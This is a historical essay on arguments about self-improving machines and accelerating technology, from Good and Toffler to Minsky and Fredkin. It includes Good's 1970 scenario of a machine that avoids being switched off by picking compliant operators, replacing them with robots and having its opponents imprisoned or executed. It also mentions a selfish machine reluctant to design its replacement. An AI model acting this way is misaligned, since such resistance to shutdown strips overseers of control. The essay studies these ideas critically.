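# Self-improving machines and accelerating technological change: the debate since 1970

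## What was the argument, and where did it come from?

In the 1970s and 1980s, several writers argued that machines able to improve their own methods would speed up technology until people could no longer adjust to it. The argument combined two bodies of writing that had developed mostly separately. Sociologists and popular authors had been describing the strain that rapid technological change puts on people, most famously Alvin Toffler in the bestseller *Future Shock* (1970). Mathematicians and computer scientists had been speculating, sometimes at the end of technical papers, about machines that design better machines. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explicitly connected the two in a 1985 paper that presented a mathematical model of runaway growth and used the phrase "future shock".

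The argument has four steps, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold.

1. Machines improve their own methods. A program must be able to work on its own way of working, and it must have some test that separates an improvement from a mere change.
2. Each gain speeds the next. The improved program has to be better at finding improvements, and the remaining improvements must not get harder to find faster than the program gets better at finding them.
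3. The gains spread to technology in general. Skill at designing programs has to carry over to medicines, engines and power stations, and slow things such as clinical trials, building work and raising money must not set the pace instead.
4. People and institutions cannot keep up. There has to be some limit to how fast people can adjust, and the machines must not lift that limit by helping them.

Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which machines improve their own ability to make improvements, so that each gain speeds the next. Much of the later debate is about this loop alone. But the loop could run for years inside a few laboratories without disturbing anybody's life. The conclusion about people also requires the gains to spread into the world faster than people can absorb them.

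### Ability, pace and control

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that machines will become more capable than people, that change will become faster than people can follow, and that people will lose control of events. In the 1950s, at least one person argued for, or at least described, each of these.

The English psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby compared the intellectual ability of machines to the power of engines. People had used physical power far beyond that of their own muscles for over a century, and in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) asked why they should not also build machines whose "synthetic" intellectual powers surpass the brain's. He thought the building could start at once. The comparison doesn't imply anything about the pace of change or about control, since steam engines were much stronger than their drivers and still stopped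 when the driver closed the valve.

The best-known early source for the claim about pace is an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Stanislaw Ulam wrote this long memoir of his friend, a mathematician who helped to found both game theory and modern computing, after von Neumann died in February 1957. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He did not make clear which of them used the word "singularity", gave no date or reasons, and did not mention intelligent machines. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also described the first draft of the memoir as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.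 The sentence is decent evidence that two eminent mathematicians talked about technology outpacing people, but it doesn't reliably establish anything more exact.

Alan Turing made the claim about control in 1951, in a passage that Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) reproduces. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. In this argument, the loss of control follows from the machines' ability, and speed makes it worse. But people could also lose control slowly, by handing one decision after another to machines only a little better than themselves, and they could keep control of very able machines that follow instructions.

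Von Neumann had also come close to the idea of machines that build better machines. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, also quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, he argued that automata below a certain critical size can produce only automata simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and "of higher potentialities" than itself. He also talked with Ulam at some point about accelerating technological change, but Ulam's sentence about that conversation doesn't connect it to these automata.

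### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether change merely becomes fast or runs away depends on how it grows, and the word "accelerating" is ambiguous about this. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow by a larger sum every year but by the same percentage, so their growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative ones. The philosopher David Thorstad draws this distinction at the start of his critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

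A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, such as four years. It eventually becomes very large, but it is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes four years, the next two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, the sum 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... never exceeds eight, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. After seven and a half years, the exponential quantity has not quite quadrupled, while the hyperbolic one has grown sixteenfold. The hyperbolic quantity's tenth doubling, which takes it past a thousand times its starting size, comes about three days before the eight years are up.

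In the equations the whole difference is one exponent. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to itself, dx/dt = kx, its doubling time is always (ln 2)/k. If it grows at a rate proportional to its own square, dx/dt = kx², the time it needs to double from x is 1/(2kx), which halves whenever x doubles. With x starting at 1 and k equal to 1/8 per year, the solution is x = 8/(8 − t), which has its doublings at exactly 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 years and no value at all at t = 8. (Mathematicians call that kind of point a pole. An "essential singularity", the phrase in Ulam's memoir, is strictly something wilder, a point near which a function settles into no orderly behaviour. Whether Ulam meant the technical term is anybody's guess.)

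In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the simplest mechanism by which doubling times would shrink. He calls it a "speed explosion" and credits it to Solomonoff's 1985 paper. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they do two years' work in one calendar year, after the second in six months, and so on, so that their speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule this out. He distinguishes a speed explosion from an "intelligence explosion", in which the machines become more intelligent and not just faster, and points out that either could happen without the other.

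If such a model gives an infinite value at some date, it must stop applying before then, and the practical question is how far growth gets first. The standard warning is a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and reached infinity in 2026. As Thorstad recounts, population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. No one could have predicted that slowdown from the curve up to 1960 alone. The same is true of any curve of technological progress, so anyone who predicts a runaway needs a reason why doubling times will keep getting shorter, as well as evidence that they have done so in the past.

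### Good's first two versions

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, turned these scattered ideas into an argument. His first version comes at the end of a lecture to IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Earlier in the lecture, Good defines learning in a way that bears directly on machines improving their own methods. An organization with an aim learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve that procedure. The method it uses to make those modifications is itself a procedure, "of type II", and an organization that improves this second procedure is learning at type II, and so on upwards. Good also saw that this is difficult because a machine has to recognize that it has improved. He could point to a mathematical criterion for simple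 cases, such as sorting points into clusters, but thought a general one hard to provide.

The closing pages are less careful. Good wrote that once a machine is capable enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. Machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

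In 1959, Good feared that people would have trouble adjusting to a sudden jump in machine ability, more than to an ever-faster loop of improvement. He thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near some critical size, so people would pass almost at once from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition, let people get used to weaker machines first, and "give human beings a chance to adapt". He was already worried about people keeping up eleven years before *Future Shock*.

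Good gave a more playful account three years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed to start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then reach that of a baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, with "explosive" defined in a note as far faster than has ever happened before in any science. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month, but he also expected overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once robots had arrived. He thought the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused.

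Good's 1962 essay contains more doubt than later quotations from him suggest. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. Machines might also hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful for looking things up, though he considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a footnote, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organization, as firms and countries can, but decided that there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence. An editor of the volume added a paragraph in square brackets suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. This is an objection to the spread of the gains, and it would apply even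 if machines did improve themselves.

In his 1959 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means somewhere between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole development. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a survey of past AI forecasts, Good thought by 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he had settled on 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without the machine, which reflects poorly on Good as a forecaster. But his argument is about what would happen if someone built a good enough machine, so the delay is no evidence for or against it.

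### The inference of 1965

The version of the argument that nearly everyone quotes is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could "design even better machines". Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

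Good replied to the objection that nobody would pay for a machine with human abilities when human beings are much cheaper to produce. He argued that a machine of ordinary ability could probably be made ultraintelligent for about double the cost. In 1962 he had estimated that the step from baby to baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Both estimates rest only on a hunch that, from an engineer's point of view, the difference between an ordinary mind and an extraordinary one is small.

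The argument doesn't specify what the new machines would be better than. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies only that it can design better machines than people can, not that it can design machines better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design something better than that, it can design a machine better than itself. That successor is more capable still and, by similar reasoning, can also design a machine better than itself.

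This yields an endless series of improvements, but an explosion also depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. To say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, Good also had to assume, though he did not say so, that designing a better machine does not get harder faster than the designers get better. Chalmers calls a version of this assumption the "proportionality thesis" and treats it as the most crucial one in the argument. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail, as Chalmers shows, if a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its maker, as Good's reasoning requires, but the series would level off about 21% above its starting point. The thesis could also fail if intelligence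 has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Even steady gains of 10% would produce no explosion if each took twice as long as the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later defender of the idea, accepts that the argument depends on this. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability a machine gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Thorstad expects those returns to fall. On this view, research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy fish are caught first, and each catch takes longer than the one before. The comparison is fair for human research, but it ignores that in Good's case each advance also makes the machine better at research. Which effect is stronger is a question of fact that a definition of ultraintelligence cannot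 settle, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

The paragraph is also mostly about machine design. Good said little about the effect on everyone else beyond predicting that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He addressed control only in a proviso, that the machine will be the last invention people need make if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain there how people would recognize a machine docile enough for its advice on control to be worth taking. Chalmers cuts the proviso from his quotation, while the novelist Vernor Vinge keeps it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good still wanted the machine built early, and he opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on it.

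## Why did Future Shock and writers on technological society say that change speeds up?

Good's intelligence explosion required a machine cleverer than any person, but the sociological side of the debate explained acceleration without one. Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, spent five years interviewing scientists, executives, psychiatrists and hippies about change. The resulting book, *Future Shock*, went through fifteen printings between July 1970 and April 1971. Most of it deals with what rapid change does to people, but it also tries to explain why change should keep getting faster, and that explanation relies on ordinary inventions such as the vacuum cleaner and the electric frying pan.

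Toffler called this acceleration the "accelerative thrust" and treated it as a social force regardless of what was changing. The sociologist William Ogburn had already described "cultural lag", the strain that arises when one part of society changes faster than another. Toffler thought that change could be too fast even if every part of society changed at the same rate, because people can respond only at a limited pace.

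### From idea to frying pan

Toffler described innovation as a cycle. Someone has a workable idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the new product spreads through society, where it gives other people new ideas. "Technology feeds on itself", he wrote. The cycle speeds up if the delays between its stages get shorter, and he gave evidence that they had. In earlier times, an invention could take generations to catch on. The first English patent for a typewriter dates from 1714, a century and a half before typewriters were sold commercially. Canning became important in the food industry a century after Nicolas Appert discovered how to can food.

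For the twentieth century, Toffler relied on two studies. Frank Lynn examined twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics, integrated circuits and synthetic leather, and found that the average time from scientific discovery to useful technology had fallen by more than 60% since the beginning of the century. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute measured how long household appliances took to get from their first sale in the United States to peak production. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, the electric range and the refrigerator, and eight years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as the electric frying pan, television and the combined washer-dryer.

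Young's comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the two periods were so different. Thirty-four years from 1914 is 1948, so the older appliances were sold through the Depression and then a war in which American factories stopped making most household appliances. Many of the newer ones went on sale in a boom. The dates also bias the newer group's average downward. An appliance introduced in 1955 that needed 34 years to reach its peak would have reached it in 1989, long after Young had finished counting. Slow sellers in the newer group therefore either drop out of the sample or seem to peak too early, which lowers the average even if appliances are not catching on any faster. Toffler does not mention any correction for this.

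Lynn's figure has the same problem if he grouped the innovations by date of discovery, since a discovery made in 1950 and first used in 1980 could not appear in a 1967 article. Even if the figure is accurate, a fall of 60% over two-thirds of a century means the delay halved about every fifty years, which is a fairly slow acceleration.

Neither Lynn nor Young measured whether the spread of a product leads to more new ideas, a step on which the circle depends. Shorter delays alone would bring each invention to market sooner without producing any more inventions. If people have new ideas at a steady rate and the delay falls from thirty years to ten, twenty extra years' worth of inventions will reach the market during the changeover, and then the old rate will resume.

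Toffler was also unclear about the kind of growth he was describing. He wrote that the output of the advanced economies doubled about every fifteen years, "and the doubling times are shrinking", which would make the growth hyperbolic. But he then calculated that a seventy-year lifetime contains perhaps five doublings, so society produces 32 times as much in a person's old age as at their birth. This is correct only if the doubling time stays at about fourteen or fifteen years, as in exponential growth. He gave the same fifteen-year doubling time for scientific journals and articles.

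Some of Toffler's other data series have an obvious limit, which he did not mention in the case of chemical elements, where the number left to discover would run out. People knew of 11 elements before Gutenberg's time and discovered about seventy more in the next 450 years, and since 1900 chemists had been isolating "the remaining elements" at a rate of one every three years.

The American historian Henry Adams had used similar curves decades earlier to propose a "law of acceleration", citing rising coal consumption as part of his evidence. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), objected that Adams should have looked at causes such as the growth of the American population, the increase in industrial cities and the shrinking of the western frontier. The objection also applies to Toffler, who listed the speed of vehicles, the size of cities, the use of energy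 and the number of books. Rising trends with separate causes are poor evidence that one force drives them all.

### A million combinations

In his best attempt to explain how technological change speeds itself up, Toffler argued that each new machine or technique lets people combine existing ones in new ways. The number of possible combinations, he wrote, "rises exponentially" while the number of machines rises arithmetically. His example was the space programme, in which engineers had linked the computer with sensing devices, communications equipment and power sources to make a "super-machine" for exploring space.

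The number of possible combinations does grow exponentially with the number of techniques, but only if combinations of every size count. People can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more from n techniques. They can form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten techniques allow 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of all sizes, while twenty allow 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations.

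But nearly all of these combinations are useless. A typewriter joined to a refrigerator counts as much as a computer joined to a rocket. Somebody has to find the useful ones, and that gets harder as the combinations multiply. An inventor who tried one combination a day would need almost 2,900 years to try every combination of twenty techniques.

The number of working combinations is also likely to grow much more slowly than the number of possible ones. Suppose, for illustration, that any two techniques have an even chance of working together, and that a larger combination works only if every pair in it does. Three techniques then have a 1 in 8 chance of working together, four have a 1 in 64 chance, and five have a 1 in 1,024 chance. With twenty techniques, combinations of ten are the most numerous, but they almost never work. Adding up the chances for combinations of every size gives about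 41 working combinations for ten techniques and about 330 for twenty. Doubling the number of techniques therefore multiplies the working combinations by about eight and the possible ones by about a thousand.

An eightfold rise is still more than a doubling, so Toffler had found a real effect, though a far weaker one than "exponentially" suggests. A combination that works may also be one that nobody wants. Toffler knew that people usually have to alter, adapt and refine machines before they fit together. He saw this work as a further spur to innovation, which it sometimes is, but it also takes time that engineers could spend on something new. Ten parts, for example, make 45 pairs to fit together.

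A machine that could pick out the promising combinations would change this calculation because it would shorten the search. Toffler wrote about computers in the same chapter and about machines that learn later in the book, so he had most of the ideas needed for this argument.

### What Toffler did with machines that learn

In his chapter on acceleration, Toffler called knowledge the fuel of technological change and the computer "a major force behind the latest acceleration in knowledge-acquisition", because computers analyse and distribute enormous quantities of data at great speed. He also thought that machines changed how people think. The clock had come before the Newtonian picture of the universe as a great clockwork, and the computer was now prompting theories about how people learn, remember and decide. In both cases people still produce the ideas, with the machine's help.

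Seven chapters later, in a section called "The Cyborgs Among Us", Toffler reported experiments by Ashby, H. D. Block, Frank Rosenblatt and others on machines that learn from their mistakes and improve their performance. He wrote that these machines outstripped human students in certain limited kinds of learning. Block, a mathematician at Cornell, told him that a machine can in principle do any definable task that a human can. Toffler also recounted how Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, then lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT.

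If Block was right, and if designing machines is a definable task, then a machine can design machines. Good had based his whole argument on that inference five years earlier. Toffler instead asked whether an airline passenger would be able to tell if the smiling clerk at the counter was a robot. He then discussed artificial limbs and a monkey's brain that surgeons had kept alive outside its body. He was concerned with what would become of human identity, and in these pages he did not ask how learning machines would affect the pace of invention.

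Toffler came closest to describing a self-improving machine in a chapter on controlling technology. Some computer experts hoped to build an assistant called OLIVER, which in its simplest form would remember birthdays, pay the rent and order razor blades. A more ambitious version would study its owner's words and choices, "update its own program" as the owner's values changed, and take over larger and larger decisions. It would rewrite itself only to match its owner's values and wouldn't become better at rewriting programs, so its learning would not be what Good's 1959 lecture called type II.

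Toffler presented OLIVER as a remedy for people with too many decisions to make. He likewise saw biochemical treatments to raise human intelligence as a possible "fantastic improvement of man's adaptability". Oddly for a book about acceleration, *Future Shock* treats greater intelligence as helping people keep up with change but not as speeding it up, although cleverer people with better assistants would presumably also invent more.

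Toffler believed that machines can learn, that computers speed up research, and that a program might one day revise itself to suit its owner. He did not write in these passages about a machine that gets better at improving machines, and the circle he described does not require one. He gave versions of the last three of the argument's four steps but left out the first.

### Who or what sets the pace?

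In Toffler's account, people do the inventing at a pace set by institutions. He described a growing research and development industry that was working to shorten the delay between idea and product. In a note, he pointed out that renting out machines added to the pressure to innovate. A company that sold a machine did not have to take it back when a better one appeared, but IBM rented out its computers and Xerox its copiers. If a rival brought out a better model, customers could return thousands of the old ones at once, so both companies spent heavily on research to stay ahead.

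Toffler wrote that "no one is in charge" of much technology. He thought that people could change this, and proposed consciously regulating new technology and holding public assemblies where ordinary citizens would set long-range goals.

The French historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul had already given a bleaker account in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. He used "technique" to mean any method that people arrive at rationally and adopt for its efficiency, from factory work to propaganda. He argued that technique augments itself, growing by "the automatic combination of prior elements" (quoted in Winner), while people take a less and less active part. Ellul thought that this progress tends to be geometric, or exponential. His idea of combination closely resembles Toffler's.

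Ellul's case depends on the claim that once people have calculated which of two methods is more efficient, they don't choose between them, just as they don't choose whether 4 is greater than 3. They only record the result, and "a machine could effect the same operation". He argued that the process needs no conscious direction, because anyone who refuses the more efficient method loses to someone who adopts it, as when only propaganda can answer propaganda.

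The comparison with 3 and 4 assumes that efficiency is a single quantity, but Ellul's own examples suggest that it isn't. He mentioned industries that had concentrated their plants as far as possible and then tried to disperse them, and decisions to give up high production for steadier production. He thought the people responsible had merely found that the old method was less efficient "from another point of view", but somebody had to decide which point of view mattered.

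Ellul also described capitalist firms that bought the patents on new machines to keep them out of use. This looks like a choice against technique, but Ellul predicted that technique would crush capitalism as a result. That has not happened, and the Soviet Union, which according to the writer he cites let technique develop freely, collapsed in 1991. His point about competition is harder to dismiss. A firm or an army may adopt a method that nobody in it likes because its rivals already use it, and that pressure can keep change going whether or not anyone wants it.

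Winner noticed that mainstream scholars wrote about industrialization much as Ellul wrote about technique. The historian David Landes described a "cumulative, self-sustaining advance in technology", and the economist Clark Kerr held that there was "no turning back". Such scholars also insisted that inventors, managers and governments choose what to build. Winner thought they described industrialization both as a process nobody can stop and as the result of free decisions, without explaining how it could be both.

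Ellul was also inconsistent about whether technique runs by itself. He told his American readers that things would go as he described only if people failed to assert themselves. If so, technique runs by itself because people have given up their part in it, and they could presumably take that part back.

Winner proposed replacing this quarrel with two questions. Are there points in technical change at which nobody's will decides the outcome? And have people become so attached to technical change that they can choose only its next step? He largely answered yes to the first. According to UMSL's lecture notes *Technological Determinism*, he held that people may control individual developments but not innovation as a whole, and that much of modern change is "drift", an accumulation of consequences that nobody intended or foresaw. On the second, he offered the idea of "reverse adaptation", in which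 people adjust their goals to fit the technical means they have, according to an excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio.

Winner therefore preferred to ask "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?", in a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes. He thought the conditions under which large technical systems operate do much of the governing, whoever is nominally in charge. People can lose control of technology through this kind of drift even if it is slow and the machines never become intelligent.

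Winner did come across the idea that machines would succeed human beings. Some of the writers he surveyed treated technology as an evolving form of life carried by humans, and expected people and machines to merge. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wondered whether "the purely organic component" would become a hindrance and have to go. But these writers were predicting where evolution would end up. Their predictions don't explain why it should speed up, since a very slow process could end in the same place.

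### Enter the ultraintelligent machine

The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz brought Good's machine into this literature. His five-page article in the journal *Leonardo*, *The Ignorance Explosion* (Lukasiewicz, 1974), is about the gap between the growth of science and what one human mind can hold. He later gave a book the same title (Lukasiewicz, 1994). One chapter moves from human intellectual capacity and the growth of science, through specialization and "the vanishing grasp", to "superhumans and superscience".

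If the scientific literature doubles every fifteen years, as Toffler's figures suggest, and a person can master only a fixed amount of it, then the share that one person can master halves every fifteen years. After a career of 45 years it is down to an eighth. This matters less because specialists can pool some of what they know and a good deal of the literature is repetitive. Still, people who make decisions about a whole field, or about several at once, can't delegate all of their understanding.

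Lukasiewicz was more careful than Good about the need for an ultraintelligent machine. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he wrote that human survival "may depend" on building one early, or that the machine may instead take over and make the human race redundant. He doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict its effects, though he could not resist speculating.

Lukasiewicz discussed human limits and Good's machine together in 1974, but he attributed the acceleration to scientists and their institutions, not to the machine. In his account, they produce more than anyone can absorb, and the machine might rescue or replace people who have already fallen behind. He didn't explain in this passage how such a machine would improve itself, or how quickly.

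The English novelist John Brunner turned Toffler's thesis into fiction in *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The novel "derives in large part" from *Future Shock*, according to the acknowledgement that Cook (2019) quotes in *Internet privacy as seen from 1975*. Its hero, Nickie Haflinger, has escaped from a secret government academy for the gifted and lives under one false identity after another. Reactor's *The Net Before the Net* (2013) describes the novel's America as changing too fast for people to keep up.

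In the novel, institutions are mostly to blame. Codina's review, *The Shockwave Rider* (2004), stresses the officials and their friends who manipulate what people may know to keep power. Toffler's OLIVER also returns. In a passage that Russell (2026) quotes in *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner*, the hero expects to be told to spy on a rival corporation's research into "olivers", electronic alter egos that spare their owners the strain of personal contacts. Toffler had offered the device as relief from too many decisions. In Brunner's version, corporations compete to develop it, so a product meant to help people keep up adds to the competition that exhausts them.

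*AI Risk & Opportunity* also credits Brunner with introducing the computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network. The worm spreads without help, but a person writes it and chooses its purpose. Two years later, in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program of this kind learns how to break into new computers and then how to make itself more intelligent.

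## How did AI researchers argue that self-improving machines would outrun people?

Between 1966 and 1988, a handful of researchers, helped by science-fiction writers, argued that programs would one day improve themselves and that people would be unable to cope with the results. They disagreed about most other questions. Their estimates of how long a machine would take to go from ordinary intelligence to something beyond human reach ranged from a few hours to about a year, and several gave no estimate. Some feared that machines would take power, and others feared that people would stop understanding the machines they relied on.

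### Minsky's threshold

Marvin Minsky, a mathematician who had helped to found artificial intelligence research at MIT, described how programs might improve themselves in a magazine article of September 1966. He set two conditions for substantial self-improvement in the passage that appears in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. The program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and it has to recognize an improvement when it finds one. Minsky saw "no inherent reason" why a machine could not do both. A program with a model of its own workings could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. Once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

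Minsky thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Von Neumann's automata below the critical size have the same limitation. The words "not quite" suggest that somewhat better programs could improve themselves, but a more capable program is usually also more complicated, and so harder to improve. Suppose a program can improve only programs a tenth as complicated as itself, and that complexity rises in proportion to ability. Then a program ten times as able is no closer to improving itself. He gave no reason in this passage to expect that ratio to rise.

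Minsky wrote that it was hard to say how close the threshold was, but unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He thought the presence of intellectually superior beings would completely change what people do and hope for, whether or not people kept some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Arthur C. Clarke quoted these lines two years later in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968).

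Clarke added a time scale. He expected "a kind of chain reaction" over a very few generations of computers, each lasting perhaps only a few months. He thought that nearly all jobs would disappear and that the world might eventually need no more than a million inhabitants. As a remedy, he proposed educating everyone to the level of the average college graduate within fifty years. This would have to be done before the chain reaction began, since he estimated that it would take only about a year.

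### The disputed forecast of 1970

The most quoted forecast of the period is probably not genuine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later.

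Muehlhauser found that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and decades later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said his team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. If so, Darrach invented the opening scene, in which he watches the robot find a ramp and push a block off a platform. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981.

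Minsky published optimistic forecasts, writing in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" and in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. His field was more divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later.

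The mechanism in Darrach's article at least matches what Minsky had published. The researchers at MIT reportedly reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one able to design a computer far more intelligent than itself, and so on. Darrach's example of a first step was work by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. They had grown tired of writing a new program for each chemistry problem, so they tried to teach the computer how they wrote such programs. Lederberg reportedly foresaw programs that write programs that write programs. But the loop would start only if a program could write programs that were better at writing programs, and a program that writes good chemistry programs may not be able to do that.

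The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that research was heading for Minsky's threshold. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people grasp what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, and that the early successes of rule-following programs on simple tasks had given way to diminishing returns. If he was right, Minsky's first condition was in doubt, because human ability did not consist of the kind of steps that programmers were writing down, and so nobody could give a program a model of its own problem-solving that would bring it to that level.

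Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, answered Dreyfus in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, in which a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" precedes one called "Nor Can Dreyfus". Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents until he read Dreyfus's report, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He also noted that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. The objection therefore counts heavily against Minsky's optimism about dates, but not against a machine that acquires its skills in another way, such as by learning from examples.

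Grabiner (1986), a historian of mathematics, describes three controversies that philosophers started because they were alarmed by the idea that if a machine can think, a thinking being is just a machine. But a machine that kept producing better designs would cause the same upheaval whether or not people called it thinking.

### Good's association

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he argued that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon was worth considering because the effects would be so enormous. He hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980.

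Good explained in the same paper why switching the machine off might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators and advise that they be well paid, choosing older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. People would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

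In this scenario, people lose control slowly, by accepting one recommendation after another. In 1959 Good had wanted people to have time to get used to clever machines, but here getting used to them puts people in danger.

Good also considered what would be lost if machines without consciousness replaced humanity. He called the result a "zombie world" and gave it a utility of zero. He thought many past human societies were worse, with negative utility, because a few people lived in luxury and most in misery. His calculation leaves out any better future that people might have made.

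The proposal for an association had little effect. Readers were more interested in details that Good had let slip about his secret wartime work with Turing. By 1982, according to another quotation in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he was wondering how anybody could design an ethical machine when philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it. This is hard to reconcile with the 1970 paper, because people who can't trust a machine to recommend its own operators shouldn't trust it on moral philosophy either.

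### Fredkin's hours and Weizenbaum's refusal

In 1979, a year before Good's deadline, Pamela McCorduck published *Machines Who Think*, a history of artificial intelligence based on interviews. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, told her he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Colleagues became annoyed, or told him to wait until it was more obvious that artificial intelligence was coming. Fredkin thought that would be too late, because once such machines started getting smart, they would be "very smart very fast" and would do in hours what had taken human society tens of thousands of years.

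Fredkin argued that machines would outrun people through speed. He imagined two machines, Sam and George, in conversation. Somebody knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the question is finished, Sam has made more utterances to George than all the people who ever lived have made, so the only possible answer is "Things in general". Taken literally, the figure is implausible, since a hundred billion people speaking 10,000 words a day for thirty years would produce about 10¹⁹ words, and Sam has perhaps three seconds. But with a far smaller gap, people would still have no way to follow what the machines were doing, even if the machines were willing to explain.

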